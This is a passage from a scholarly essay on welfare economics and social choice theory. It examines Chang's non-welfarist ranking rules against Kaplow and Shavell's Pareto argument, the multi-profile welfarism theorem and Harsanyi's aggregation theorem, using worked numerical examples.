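With x, w and y+ as the feasible options, F ranks x highest, but y+ dominates it, so A is empty and C contains only x. B contains y+, and w falls in D because person 2 is worse off in w than in x. F* therefore ranks y+ first, x second and w third. If y+ were not feasible, nothing would dominate x, and F* would rank x first even though w has 1.4 units more total welfare. F* would then give the literature much more weight than it could have if it only broke ties in total welfare.

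The choice of y+ is odd, however. F would choose x, and a utilitarian would choose w, but F* chooses y+, which F ranks last and which has a lower total than w. The literature is lost in both w and y+, so counting it has reduced total welfare by 0.4 units without preserving any of it. Chang's explanation would be that x sets the baseline. Each person had a right to x, where person 2 has 10, so she can refuse w, where she has only 9. Counting a literature that neither person reads has therefore determined how they divide the benefits of losing it.

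Chang designed his second rule, F**, for infinite sets of options, where there may be no best option for F* to start from. It begins with the whole ranking by F and uses a welfarist rule to break ties. Within the resulting ranks, options that nothing dominates get priority. Any option that still ranks below options it dominates then moves up to just above the highest-ranked of them. If several options land in the same gap, the procedure starts again among them. In the example, y+ moves from last place to just above x, so F** gives the same order as F*.

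Chang offers both rules as counterexamples to Kaplow and Shavell's claim that weak Pareto rules out every non-welfarist evaluation. He doesn't defend either as the right theory of social welfare. By his account, their theorem covers only non-welfarist rules that satisfy continuity and a condition he calls independence. Taggart (2016), in *Fairness Versus Welfare*, also argues that Kaplow and Shavell misstated what their Pareto argument proves, and that the argument gives no separate reason to accept any part of welfare economics.

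### A billionth of a cent

Kaplow and Shavell reply that continuity requires little more than taking fairness seriously. If a rule violates it in the way Chang needs, then saving everyone a billionth of a cent in administrative costs can outweigh any unfairness, however great. They add that even someone who would trade fairness against costs at a trillion to one satisfies continuity, so their proof applies to her. They also note that this discontinuity is the reverse of the one in the familiar claim that no amount of money can justify an injustice.

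Chang answers that costs outweigh unfairness under his rules only when everyone agrees to waive the right to the fair outcome. If even one person prefers the fair outcome, he says, fairness takes priority over any welfarist concern. He also points out that a continuity requirement would exclude purely welfarist rules, such as one that ranks states by average utility and breaks ties by total utility. He thinks the requirement appeals mainly to people who are used to weighing all values on one scale.

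Both sides describe F* correctly, but about different comparisons. F* ranks the option with the literature lower when the choice is between x and a version of y with one more grain of rice for each person, but higher when the choice is between x and w, even though that means 1.4 fewer units of welfare. So "infinitesimal" is the wrong word for the weight F* gives the literature, at least when there are few options.

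F* gives the literature less weight when people can compensate one another. Suppose that saving the literature uses up one unit of welfare, so that the two people can share 20 units if it is saved or 21 if it is not, in any proportions. F ranks saving it higher, by 22 to 21. But for every way of sharing 20 units there is a way of sharing 21 that both people prefer, so F* ranks saving it lower. F* therefore ranks saving the literature above a higher total of welfare only if the extra welfare cannot be shared so that everyone gains.

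Chang stresses that exact compensation of that kind is rare in real societies. He expects that almost any departure from the fair outcome will leave at least one person worse off or offend someone who believes in F. A policymaker with limited time should therefore usually follow F, and depart from it only when a gain for everyone is easy to find. In this example nobody cares about the literature, by stipulation, so there are no believers to offend. The likelihood that someone would lose does help protect it, since few policies benefit everybody, but that protection then comes from the difficulty of compensating the losers, which has nothing to do with the literature's value.

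A small change in one person's utility can reverse F*'s choice. Compare x with a state that has no literature and utilities (11.9, 9.99). F ranks x higher, by 22 to 21.89, and person 2 is slightly better off in x, so F* chooses x when these are the only two options. If person 2 instead had 10.01 in the other state, everyone would prefer that state and F* would choose it. A change of 0.02 for person 2 therefore decides whether person 1 gains 1.9 units. Kaplow and Shavell had called this sort of switch odd, using an example in which a penny made the difference. Chang replies that the two cases differ in kind, because leaving x would make somebody worse off for another person's sake in the first case but would make nobody worse off in the second. This is reasonable as a defence of fairness between people.

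### Options that nobody will choose

The second dispute is about feasibility. With all three states available, F* ranks y+ above w. If saving the literature becomes impossible, only w and y+ remain. F ranks w higher and nothing dominates it, so F* puts w first. Removing x therefore reverses the order of the other two, even though F* would not have chosen x.

Chang accepts this. The condition that his rules violate, which he calls "independence", requires the ranking of two options to depend only on information about those two. Social choice theorists also use that name for a condition on different utility profiles. Chang defends the violation with a case from Sen's paradox about liberal rights. In it, one man waives his right not to read a book because someone else would otherwise read it, a threat that works only if the other person could read it.

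Kaplow and Shavell call the position "absurd". They say that a person who has thought through every case cannot hold both that one regime is morally better than another and that it is worse, depending on which other options are available. They also raise two practical objections. Finding out which options are feasible costs money, even if nobody will choose them, and people could spend resources on making an option feasible just to change the result. In the example, person 2 gets 9 if w wins and 10.5 if y+ wins, so she would pay for a workable plan to rescue the literature, knowing that nobody would carry it out.

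Chang replies that if someone can credibly threaten to make an option feasible, it already counts as feasible, so that person need not spend the money. He adds that the decision to investigate feasibility is itself a social choice, and that a sensible standard of fairness would take the cost of investigating into account. This removes some of the waste, but it doesn't explain why the existence of a workable rescue plan should affect a choice between two states in which no rescue happens.

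Kaplow and Shavell also give an example in which Bill is the richest and most unpleasant person in a society where everyone else is close to starving (regime A). In regime B, everyone else is much better off, but Bill loses a cent and suffers a trivial violation of one of his rights. Regime C violates no rights. Compared with A, it leaves Bill much worse off and everyone else better off, but it is worse than B for everyone. If only A and B are available, Bill can insist on his right, so A wins. If C is also available, it beats A on overall welfare, but everyone prefers B to C, so B wins.

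Chang says the example is disturbing only because it assumes an unreasonable theory of fairness, one that lets Bill veto the relief of mass misery over a cent. He is right about the choice of A over B, but the reversal doesn't need an unreasonable standard. It also happens with w and y+, where F counts both people equally and gives the literature a modest fixed weight.

Any rule that follows F whenever there are two options and people disagree about them will also depend on which options are available. In a choice between x and w it ranks x higher, and in a choice between w and y+ it ranks w higher. With all three available, weak Pareto and transitivity force it to change one of those rankings. F* changes the second. Chang mentions another procedure that changes the first. It takes the options that nothing dominates, puts the one that F ranks highest at the top, removes it and repeats. Here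 that gives w, then y+, then x. This is the better result for someone who cares about total welfare and the literature, since the literature is lost in both w and y+, and w has the higher total. But the availability of y+ then reverses the order of x and w.

### Ranking everything at once

One could avoid the dependence on feasible options by ranking all possible states once and using that ranking whatever the options are. Chang doesn't do this, because he thinks a social ranking should guide choices among feasible options. A single ranking would also give the literature very little weight. Suppose that utilities come in steps of 0.1, and that over a wide range every combination is possible with and without the literature. In w the two people have (12.4, 9), so w dominates the state in which they have (12.3, 8.9) and the literature exists. F is 23.2 for that state, so F** moves w above it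 and therefore above x, for which F is only 22. Every state without the literature moves up in the same way. The literature can then outweigh a loss of at most 0.2 units of total welfare, and even less if the steps are smaller.

This supports Kaplow and Shavell's general suspicion that Chang's procedures guarantee a final ranking that respects weak Pareto, but not one that keeps any substantial concern for fairness. They also object that, with continuously varying options, F** would need infinitely many steps and the old ranks would leave no real numbers free for the new ones. Chang answers that new ranks don't need new numbers, since one can split rank 10 into 10a, 10b and 10c, much as leximin splits ties. He also suggests replacing the endless repetition with a welfarist rule that finishes the ranking after one round. Both answers seem reasonable, but they don't restore the weight that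 the literature loses when there are many options.

Fairness plays a larger role in Chang's own example. Two people who would enjoy wealth equally must divide a fixed amount of it, and one of them also takes pleasure in the other's losses. If malicious pleasure counts, maximising total utility gives the malicious person more. Chang's F excludes that pleasure and recommends equal shares. The two people also face a separate choice, in which both prefer a different option from the one F recommends. F* selects the option they both prefer and keeps the equal division of wealth.

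Kaplow and Shavell say that the only fairness left in this example concerns distribution, and that they never meant to exclude purely distributive principles. Chang replies that their earlier work excluded only distributive principles that use nothing except utilities, whereas F* also depends on where the utility comes from. If they now count F* as welfarist, he says, their theorem becomes the tautology that the Pareto principle implies the Pareto principle. He is right on their original definition, because F* can rank one state above another with the same utilities. But Kaplow and Shavell's description fits what happens to the literature with x, w and y+, where it ultimately affects only who gets how much.

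Kaplow and Shavell (2003), in *Fairness Versus Welfare*, also argue from societies in which everyone is in the same position. If a principle fails in so simple a case, they say, nobody can defend it by replying that the case at hand is different. This is a good objection to applying F everywhere, but it doesn't refute F*, since identically placed people would all waive their right to the fair outcome, as Chang points out. In 2004 Kaplow and Shavell still called the assumptions their critics had challenged compelling, and believed that most non-welfarist philosophers would accept them.

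### Whose right is the literature?

Chang's case for F* is strongest for values like fairness, the kind he has in mind. If an outcome is unfair, he argues, it is unfair to at least one person. That person has a complaint, and it makes sense to let her drop it for something she prefers. For example, a victim might prefer quick payment from a public fund to a verdict against the person who injured her. She can reasonably say that nobody else should insist on the verdict for her.

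The literature involves no such person. Neither of the two people reads it or is wronged by its loss, so it is hard to see what they are waiving when they each accept a grain of rice and let it disappear. When person 2 holds out for x because it gives her 10 instead of 9.99, she is using the literature to protect a hundredth of a unit of her own welfare. F* can take any ranking as input, including one with a holistic term. But someone who thinks a literature matters apart from what it does for anyone has no reason to think that two people who have never read it can settle the matter by agreeing.

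## Comparing societies: the welfarism theorem of social choice and its independence condition

An evaluator can be a strict welfarist within each society and still use different formulas for different societies, adding up utilities in one and favouring the worst-off in another. Neither Pareto indifference nor Kaplow and Shavell's theorem prevents this, because both deal with one profile at a time. If she chooses each formula based on the society's history or traditions, facts other than welfare affect her judgements, even though she never overrides a unanimous interest.

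Whether she may do this depends on how the rankings for different profiles have to fit together. Social choice theorists study this question using what Sen called a social welfare functional, a rule that takes any profile and returns a social ordering of the states. One such rule ranks states by their total utility. The people and the states stay the same from one profile to another, and only the utility functions change. It is convenient to think of each profile as a separate society, as Kaplow and Shavell do.

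### One ordering for every profile

The welfarism theorem uses three conditions, and it needs at least three states.

- Unrestricted domain: the functional returns an ordering for every logically possible profile.
- Pareto indifference: the social ordering satisfies it in every profile.
- Independence: if two profiles agree on everyone's utility in one state and on everyone's utility in another, they rank those two states the same way.

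Given an unrestricted domain, a functional satisfies Pareto indifference and independence if and only if the same ordering of lists of utilities determines the ranking of states in every profile. Several economists proved versions of this in the 1970s, including Sen, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers in 1977, and Peter Hammond in 1979.

For the main case of the proof, take four different states a, b, c and d. Profile P gives a and b the utilities (10, 10) and (12, 9), and profile Q gives c and d those same utilities. We want to show that P ranks a against b as Q ranks c against d. Since every profile is allowed, there is also a profile M in which the two pairs match:

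| Profile | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (10, 10) | (12, 9) | anything | anything |
| M | (10, 10) | (12, 9) | (10, 10) | (12, 9) |
| Q | anything | anything | (10, 10) | (12, 9) |

1. P and M agree on a and b, so by independence they rank a against b the same way.
2. In M, a is as good as c and b is as good as d, by Pareto indifference. By transitivity, M ranks a against b as it ranks c against d.
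3. M and Q agree on c and d, so by independence they rank c against d the same way.

So the evaluator must treat (10, 10) and (12, 9) alike wherever they turn up. The same steps work for any other two lists.

If the two pairs overlap, the proof may take more steps. The hardest case is a swap, where P gives a and b the utilities (10, 10) and (12, 9) and Q reverses them. The proof then uses a third state, c, replacing b by c, then a by b, then c by a, with a new profile for each replacement. This is why the theorem needs three states. With only two, an evaluator could always prefer a to b unless each person had the same utility in both. She would satisfy all three conditions, but she would rank (10, 10) above (12, 9) when a has utilities (10, 10) and below it when b has them.

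As in the single-society proof, we can now rank the lists according to how the states that have them are ranked. This ranking is transitive because, for any three lists, some profile assigns them to three different states. Conversely, an evaluator who applies one ordering of lists in every profile satisfies Pareto indifference and independence.

### Pairing any state with any utilities

The unrestricted domain guarantees that profile M exists, but it also allows some strange profiles. Let a be a state in which person 1 spends forty years in a cell with an untreated illness. In some profile, her utility is 1,000 in a and −1,000 in a state where she is free and healthy. She has bizarre tastes if utility measures preference, but the profile seems impossible if utility measures well-being. Nebel (2024), in *A choice-functional characterization of welfarism*, reports that several writers reject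 the unrestricted domain because they think a complete description of a state already fixes how well off everyone is.

This objection helps a non-welfarist less than she might hope, because it leaves only one profile, and for a single profile Pareto indifference implies welfarism even without the independence condition.

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2004), in *Multi-Profile Welfarism*, accept that a severe disability, for instance, may limit how well a life can go. But they keep the unlikely profiles because they use profiles to find out what a principle implies, not to predict what will happen. This is a fair defence of moderately unlikely profiles, but it is harder to see what we learn about a principle by applying it to a case that could not arise.

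Nebel proves a version of the theorem with a weaker domain condition, which allows everyone's utilities to be whole numbers in every profile. Roughly, any utilities that some states can have, other states must be able to have too. This still requires a profile in which the cell has the utilities of a good life, if any state has those. Nebel also notes that the utilities of some states could be the same in every profile, as long as the utilities of enough other states can vary, and he leaves open how much further the condition could be weakened.

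### What independence leaves out

The evaluator with F = U1 + U2 + 2L satisfies independence because she ranks any two states using only the utilities and the fate of the literature in those two states. Her formula violates only Pareto indifference.

Fleurbaey (2003), in *On the informational basis of social choice*, works out which information each condition lets an evaluator use. Independence lets her use every feature of the two states she is comparing, so she could be a utilitarian about one pair of states and an egalitarian about another, but it doesn't let her use people's utilities in any other state. Pareto indifference lets her use everyone's whole utility function, including how people rank states that are not under comparison, but she must count two states as equally good if everyone has the same utility in both. Under both conditions together, she can use only people's utilities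 in the two states.

Economists usually call the condition "independence of irrelevant alternatives". Fleurbaey dislikes the name because everybody agrees that we should ignore irrelevant information, but people disagree about whether utilities in other states are irrelevant.

One difficulty with independence is that the same numbers can represent different levels of welfare if the unit of measurement changes. Morreau and Weymark consider two states with utilities (40, 70) and (50, 50), and an evaluator who prefers the first for its higher total. Everyone's welfare then really falls by half, to (20, 35) and (25, 25). She gives priority to the worst-off when anybody is below some threshold, say 30, so she now prefers the second state. Finally, someone halves the unit of measurement, which returns the numbers to (40, 70) and (50, 50) without changing anyone's life. She should still prefer the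 second state, but independence requires her to prefer the first, as she did when the numbers were last the same. Morreau and Weymark therefore apply independence only between profiles that use the same scale. This repair is sensible, and it does not let rights or literatures count in the evaluation, since the theorem still holds when the scale is fixed.

A more serious objection starts from fairness. In an example from Fleurbaey, Ann and Brian divide 11 units each of two goods, which we can call rice and wine. There are two ways of dividing them:

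| Division | Ann's rice and wine | Brian's rice and wine | Ann's utility | Brian's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 4 and 6 | 7 and 5 | 20 | 24 |
| q | 5 and 7 | 6 and 4 | 24 | 20 |

An impartial evaluator who knows only the utilities has to call p and q equally good, since q just swaps Ann's and Brian's utilities. But two different profiles produce these utilities. In the first, both people love wine. Ann's utility is her rice plus three times her wine, minus 2, and Brian's is his rice plus three times his wine, plus 2. Each of them then finds the two bundles in p equally good, whereas in q Brian prefers Ann's bundle to his own. In the second profile, both love rice. Ann's utility is three times her rice plus her wine, plus 2, and Brian's is three times his rice plus his wine, minus 2. Now nobody envies the other in q, but Ann envies Brian in p.

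The economist Elisha Pazner proposed a rule in 1979 that takes account of this. For each person, find the fraction of the total supply that she would consider exactly as good as the bundle she has. Then rank divisions by the lowest of these fractions. Half of everything is 5.5 units of each good, which gives the wine-loving Ann 5.5 + 16.5 − 2 = 20, the same as her bundle in p. Her fraction in p is therefore 50%. The others are as follows, to the nearest per cent:

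| Profile | Ann in p | Brian in p | Ann in q | Brian in q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both love wine | 50% | 50% | 59% | 41% |
| Both love rice | 41% | 59% | 50% | 50% |

The rule puts p first if they love wine and q first if they love rice, although each person's utility from p is the same in both profiles, as is her utility from q. It therefore violates independence. It is complete, transitive and continuous, and it satisfies weak Pareto, because each person's fraction goes up when she gets something she prefers. It also satisfies Pareto indifference, so it must be welfarist within each profile. When they love wine, it ranks divisions by the lower of (UA + 2)/44 and (UB − 2)/44, where UA and UB are Ann's and Brian's utilities. When they love rice, it uses the lower of (UA − 2)/44 and (UB + 2)/44.

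The theorem doesn't apply to Pazner's rule because the rule violates independence by using information about how Ann and Brian value bundles that neither division gives them. The rule is also limited to cases where people want more of each good and care about their own share, but this restriction doesn't explain why the theorem fails to apply, since economists have proved versions of it for economic domains as well.

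A welfarist can answer that if Brian's envy makes his life worse, his utility should already be lower. Fleurbaey agrees that independence looks harmless once the utilities include everything that matters about each person's situation. But then someone has to decide what the utilities include before the theorem can be applied, and most of the ethical argument will be about that decision. He thinks independence should be the conclusion of such an argument, not an axiom. He finds it unacceptable when utility means subjective satisfaction, as it ordinarily does in economics.

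### Two kinds of welfarism

Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Howard Chang made this point against Kaplow and Shavell in a comment published in 2003. According to Kaplow and Shavell's reply, the three critics accepted the theorem for a single profile of utility functions. They objected that welfarism, as social choice theorists use the term, also requires the same function of utilities for every profile. Ruling out evaluators who violate only this further requirement takes extra assumptions, such as independence. Pazner's rule, for example, respects unanimity and is continuous, but it is not welfarist in the social choice theorist's sense.

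Kaplow and Shavell replied in 2004 that they agreed but that it didn't matter, because they had aimed only at evaluators who use something besides utilities to rank the options within a given society. People who hold that punishment should fit the crime do this openly. If two legal regimes in one society give everyone the same utilities, but punishments always fit the crime under the first and never do under the second, anyone who holds this principle prefers the first. Kaplow and Shavell add that defenders of such principles would not be satisfied if every society were purely welfarist internally and non-welfare facts only explained why societies used different welfare functions.

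This is right for retributive punishment and for the literature, since F already ranks x above y within a single society. But the reply doesn't cover every critic of standard welfare economics. In *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*, Fleurbaey (2006) discusses a dilemma that the philosopher Richard Arneson posed for John Rawls, who wanted to compare people by their shares of goods such as income and authority. If the same weights for these goods apply to everyone, some people's situations will be judged by another person's idea of a good life. If the weights follow each person's own preferences, the view seems to turn into welfarism. Fleurbaey argues that fairness offers a third possibility. Pazner's fractions show how it might work, since they follow Ann's own preferences between rice and wine without measuring how much satisfaction she gets. Someone who wants this kind of fairness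 would be content with a rule that is welfarist within each society.

### Choosing without a social ordering

The proofs all use a transitive ranking, and an evaluator who wants to keep the literature might give that up. Nebel asks what remains of the theorem if she has no social ordering. He starts from a choice function, which specifies the acceptable options in every finite menu. He calls her a welfarist within a profile if her choices depend only on the utilities of the options on the menu.

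Someone can be a welfarist in this sense without ranking options consistently. In one of Nebel's examples there are eight people and three options:

| Option | Person 1 | Persons 2 and 3, each | Persons 4 to 8, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| b | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The evaluator measures a person's harm in an option as the gap between that person's utility there and the highest utility the menu offers them. She ignores harms that are less than half as large as a harm they compete with, adds up the rest and chooses the option with the smallest total. When all three options are available, person 1 can lose 3 units, so the losses of 1 unit that persons 4 to 8 face are too small to count. The totals are 4 for a, 3 for b and 7 for c, and she chooses b. If a is removed, person 1 is equally well off in b and c. The largest harm is now 2, so losses of 1 unit are half as large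 and do count. The totals are 5 for b and 4 for c, and she chooses c. No single ordering of the options could produce both choices, even though she used only information about utilities.

In place of transitivity, Nebel uses conditions about redundant options, meaning options that have the same utilities as something else on the menu. He proves that choices within a profile are welfarist if and only if they satisfy all three of these:

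- If two options on a menu have the same utilities, either both are acceptable or neither is.
- Removing redundant options never makes an acceptable option unacceptable.
- When someone adds redundant options, the options that were acceptable before either all stay acceptable or all stop being so.

If we add independence, his weaker domain condition and infinitely many states, one choice function on lists of utilities governs every profile.

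These conditions are weak, but they still rule out the position of the evaluator from the single-society proof, who used F but called states with equal utilities equally good. Both people have 10 in x and in y, the literature survives only in x, and z gives them (12, 9) without it. She accepts only x from the menu of x and z, and only z from the menu of y and z. Now suppose all three are available. Since x and y have the same utilities, she must accept both or neither. If she accepts both, then y should remain acceptable when x is removed, but from y and z she accepts only z. If she accepts neither, she accepts z, which should remain acceptable when y is removed, but from x and z she accepts only x. She therefore cannot keep her position just by giving up a social ordering. She would have to claim that removing an option can matter even when another option with exactly the same utilities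 remains.

The values assigned to people in Nebel's mathematics need not be levels of welfare. They could also represent whether someone's rights are respected or what she deserves. The conditions then yield a wider view that he calls individualism, on which choices depend only on facts about individuals. He expects many critics of welfarism to find this view acceptable. The lover of the literature will not accept it, because the literature's survival is not a characteristic of either person.

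### When the other facts vary too

The standard theorem varies people's utilities across profiles but holds everything else about each state fixed. Blackorby and colleagues point out that this makes it impossible to see how a principle uses non-welfare information. For example, an evaluator might give person 1's utility a weight of 2 because she is hardworking in every state. The resulting formula, 2U1 + U2, is welfarist and does not show the reason for the weight.

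Their version therefore lets the other facts vary too. Each profile now contains a utility function for each person and records of facts about each person and about society, such as whether the press is free. They also weaken independence, so that the ranking of two states must be the same under two profiles only if the utilities and all the other facts in both states are the same in both profiles. This weaker condition doesn't stop an evaluator from using non-welfare facts. Their domain contains every combination of utilities and other facts.

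They prove that Pareto indifference and the weaker independence condition still imply welfarism. To illustrate the argument, let a and c each have utilities (10, 10), and b and d each have (12, 9).

1. In one profile, the literature survives in a and b and is lost in c and d. By Pareto indifference, a is as good as c and b is as good as d, so a stands to b as c stands to d.
2. In another profile, the utilities are the same but the literature is lost in all four states. Nothing about c or d has changed, so by independence they keep their order.
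3. Pareto indifference applies to this profile as well, so a again stands to b as c stands to d.

The evaluator thus ranks (10, 10) against (12, 9) in the same way whether the literature survives in both states or in neither. She cannot prefer a state because the literature survives in it, and she also cannot let a literature that survives in both states influence how she trades off the two people's interests.

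The proof depends on profiles in which some states have the literature and others lack it, and it can fail with fewer profiles. Blackorby and colleagues give an example with two people, four states and only two possible records of the other facts, chosen so that no state has the same facts in both. The independence condition therefore never links the two records. An evaluator can rank states by the sum of utilities under the first record, and by the higher utility plus three times the lower one under the second. She then prefers (10, 1) to (5, 5) under the first record, by 11 to 10, and (5, 5) to (10, 1) under the second, by 20 to 13. She satisfies Pareto indifference and independence, but no single ordering of utilities matches her rankings under both records.

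### Facts that are the same in every option

Their example is artificial, but a more natural one gives the same result. Some facts, most obviously those about the past, are the same in every available option. Suppose the government took person 1's land a generation ago and gave it to person 2's family. An evaluator might therefore count person 1's utility twice and rank the available states by 2U1 + U2, but use U1 + U2 in a society with no such history.

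| Utilities | U1 + U2 (no injustice) | 2U1 + U2 (past injustice) |
|---|---|---|
| (9, 5) | 14 | 23 |
| (6, 10) | 16 | 22 |

She prefers (6, 10) where there was no injustice and (9, 5) where there was. A fact other than anyone's welfare has reversed her choice, and she has not given up any Pareto condition. Both formulas go up when one person gains and nobody loses, and both rank two available states equally if they have the same utilities. Both are also continuous, so Kaplow and Shavell's proof does not show that she violates a Pareto condition. She is not partial to person 1 as such, since she would have given the double weight to person 2 if his family had lost the land.

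Facts about a whole society can play the same role. If a people have held their land in common for centuries, and no available option changes this, an evaluator might take it as a reason to give the lower utility three times the weight of the higher one when she compares states for them, and to use the simple sum for other societies. The tradition then determines the form of the welfare function but is not counted in it as a separate good.

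This works only if the fact is the same in every option. Suppose the evaluator must also rank two states in which nobody ever took person 1's land, again with utilities (9, 5) and (6, 10). By Pareto indifference, each is as good as the state with the same utilities in which the injustice occurred. She prefers (9, 5) where the injustice occurred, so by transitivity she must also prefer it where it didn't. Her weight of 2 then applies to a person who has suffered no wrong. If she ranks the states without the injustice by the plain sum instead, she must give up Pareto indifference or transitivity.

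If she must rank all possible worlds together, she loses this opening, because the worlds have different pasts and no historical fact is common to all of them. She can keep it only by declining to compare worlds with different pasts. Her ranking is then incomplete, and it violates Pareto indifference and weak Pareto between such worlds. But this seems a minor drawback, because nobody ever has to choose between two pasts. Her position is also more stable than Chang's rules, whose rankings depend on which options are feasible. A new plan or invention can make more options feasible, but not one in which the land was never taken.

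The tradition of common ownership is less secure, because someone may propose to end it. Once the options include both keeping and ending it, with the same utilities available either way, Pareto indifference and transitivity require one formula for all of them. Similarly, if the literature disappeared centuries ago, its loss is the same in every option and could be a reason to give extra weight to the descendants of the people who wrote it. But if the literature is still alive and the choice is whether to save it, under Pareto indifference its survival has no weight.

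## Harsanyi's aggregation theorem: unanimity over lotteries

So far, every option has been a state that would come about for certain, but real choices usually involve risk. A government that pays for an archive only raises the chance that a literature survives. People can agree about which of two risky options they prefer, and in the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi proved that an evaluator who respects such agreement and handles risk in the standard way has to rank states by a weighted sum of people's utilities. This restricts her much more tightly than the earlier results, which did not involve risk.

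### Expected utility

A lottery assigns a probability to each state. A state that is certain counts as a lottery with one possible result. Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to rank lotteries, and *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) explains it with an example about fruit. Suppose someone likes bananas most and coconuts least, and we assign a utility of 1 to a banana and 0 to a coconut. If she is indifferent between a strawberry and a lottery with a 70% chance of a banana and a 30% chance of a coconut, the strawberry has a utility of 0.7. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability, and she prefers lotteries with higher expected utility. Utilities that represent her preferences in this way are called von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Their zero and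 unit are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale, but on every such scale the strawberry is 70% of the way from the coconut to the banana.

These numbers exist if her ranking of lotteries satisfies four axioms. It must be complete and transitive. If one lottery is better than another, it must remain better when we mix the same chance of a third lottery into both. Decision theorists call this "independence", but it is unrelated to the independence condition on profiles, so "the mixture axiom" is a clearer name here. The last axiom is continuity in probabilities instead of rice. If p is better than q and q is better than r, then a high enough chance of p, with r otherwise, is better than q, and a low enough chance is worse.

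### The theorem and its proof

Take a finite set of states and a fixed list of people, each of whom ranks lotteries by expected utility. Suppose that society also ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function V, and that Pareto indifference holds for lotteries, so that two lotteries are equally good socially if each person has the same expected utility in both. The theorem in Harsanyi (1955), *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, is that there are then weights a1, …, an and a constant b such that, in every state,

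V = a1U1 + a2U2 + … + anUn + b.

Harsanyi understood that this excludes values other than individual welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that he wanted moral evaluation to make no appeal to "the separate interests of a superindividual state or of impersonal cultural values".

His own proof had a gap, which they trace to an unstated assumption that one person's outcomes can occur in any combination with another's. Linear algebra makes the assumption unnecessary. The proof here follows the one that Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, sketch, and a small example shows how it works:

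| State | U1 | U2 | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| s2 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| s3 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| s4 | 2 | 1 | ? |
| s5 | 4 | 4 | ? |

The evaluator can choose any values of V for the first three states, and some weights will always fit them. With these numbers, the formula is V = 2U1 + U2 + 1. Her three choices then determine V in s4 and s5. State s4 gives each person the same utility as a lottery with a 25% chance of s1, a 50% chance of s2 and a 25% chance of s3, so by Pareto indifference V in s4 is 0.25 + 4.5 + 1.25 = 6. An even chance of s2 or s3 gives each person an expected utility of 2, and so does an even chance of s1 or s5. V in s1 and V in s5 must therefore add up to 9 + 5 = 14, and since V in s1 is 1, V in s5 is 13. The formula gives the same values for s4 and s5.

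The general proof repeats these steps.

1. Write each state as a column of numbers, with a 1 at the top and everyone's utilities below it.
2. Go through the states in order, and keep a state only if its column is not a sum of multiples of the columns already kept.
3. Since the columns that remain are linearly independent, we can choose the weights and the constant so that the formula equals V in every state we kept.
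4. Let z be a state we did not keep. Its column is a sum of multiples of the kept columns, and these multiples add up to 1 because every column has a 1 at the top.
5. If some of the multiples are negative, move them to the same side as z. Both sides now have the same positive total, and dividing by it turns each side into a lottery.
6. Each person has the same expected utility in these two lotteries, so by Pareto indifference V has the same expected value in both. This determines V in z from its values in the kept states. The formula satisfies the same equation, so it gives the right value for z too.

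The proof holds regardless of what else differs between the two lotteries. V would have to assign them the same value even if the literature were certain to survive in one and certain to disappear in the other.

### The signs of the weights

Pareto indifference alone allows zero or negative weights. The formula V = U1 − U2 satisfies it, although society then gains whenever person 2 loses. If we add strong Pareto, we can always choose positive weights. This is easy to see when each person has a preference between some pair of lotteries that leaves everyone else indifferent. Only her term in the formula differs between the two, so strong Pareto requires her weight to be positive. This holds even if her preferences are malicious, though Harsanyi wanted to remove antisocial preferences from the utilities before adding them up.

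Without that much diversity among people, the weights are not unique. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) give an example of this kind in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. If U3 always equals U1 + U2, then U1 + U2 + U3 and 3U1 + 3U2 − U3 are the same function. Both formulas therefore rank every lottery the same way, even though the negative weight in the second seems to count person 3's welfare as bad for society.

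Weak Pareto is enough for the theorem if there are two lotteries, r and s, such that everyone strictly prefers r to s. Suppose that everyone is indifferent between p and q, but V is higher for p. Mix a small chance of r into q and the same small chance of s into p. Everyone now prefers the lottery based on q, but if the chance is small enough, V is still higher for the one based on p. This violates weak Pareto, so an evaluator who accepts weak Pareto must also accept Pareto indifference. The small chance of something everyone prefers plays the same role as half a sack of rice for each person in Kaplow and Shavell's proof, but no separate assumption of continuity in rice is needed, because small changes in probabilities change expected values only slightly. The weights can then be chosen so that none is negative and at least one is positive, but weak Pareto still allows V to be U1 alone, with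 person 2 ignored.

Weak Pareto is empty if no lottery is better for everyone than another. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, discusses an example of Weymark's with three states and two people whose interests are exactly opposed. Their utilities in the three states are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), and V is 0, 0 and 1. We can add that the literature survives only in the third state, so that V measures only its survival. No lottery is better than another for one person without being worse for the other, so V can't violate weak or strong Pareto. Only Pareto indifference excludes V, because V ranks the third state above the second even though each person has the same utility in both. But the example requires a society in which there is nothing that both people want more of.

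### A conflict that certain states hide

With lotteries, the evaluator who values the literature can disagree with everyone even when there is no rice and no two states give the same utilities. Suppose she uses V = U1 + U2 + L and there are only three states. In A both people have 0 and the literature is lost, in B both have 1 and it survives, and in C both have 2 and it is lost.

| Option | Expected utility of each person | Chance that the literature survives | Expected V |
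|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| B | 1 | 100% | 3 |
| C | 2 | 0% | 4 |
| 50% A, 50% C | 1 | 0% | 2 |
| 40% A, 60% C | 1.2 | 0% | 2.4 |

She ranks C above B and B above A, and so do both people. A utilitarian would give the same ranking, so you couldn't tell from it that she cares about the literature. It also counts as welfarist by the single-society definition. But both people prefer the 40/60 lottery to B, by 1.2 to 1, while she prefers B, by 3 to 2.4. She also ranks B above the even lottery, which both people consider just as good as B. She opposes their shared preference whenever the chance of C is more than 50% and less than 75%. At exactly 75% she is indifferent, although they both prefer the lottery.

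Her concern for the literature doesn't change how she ranks the three states, but it changes how far apart she places them. B is halfway between A and C for both people, but she places it three quarters of the way up. To satisfy Pareto indifference, she would have to place B exactly halfway, which amounts to giving the literature no weight.

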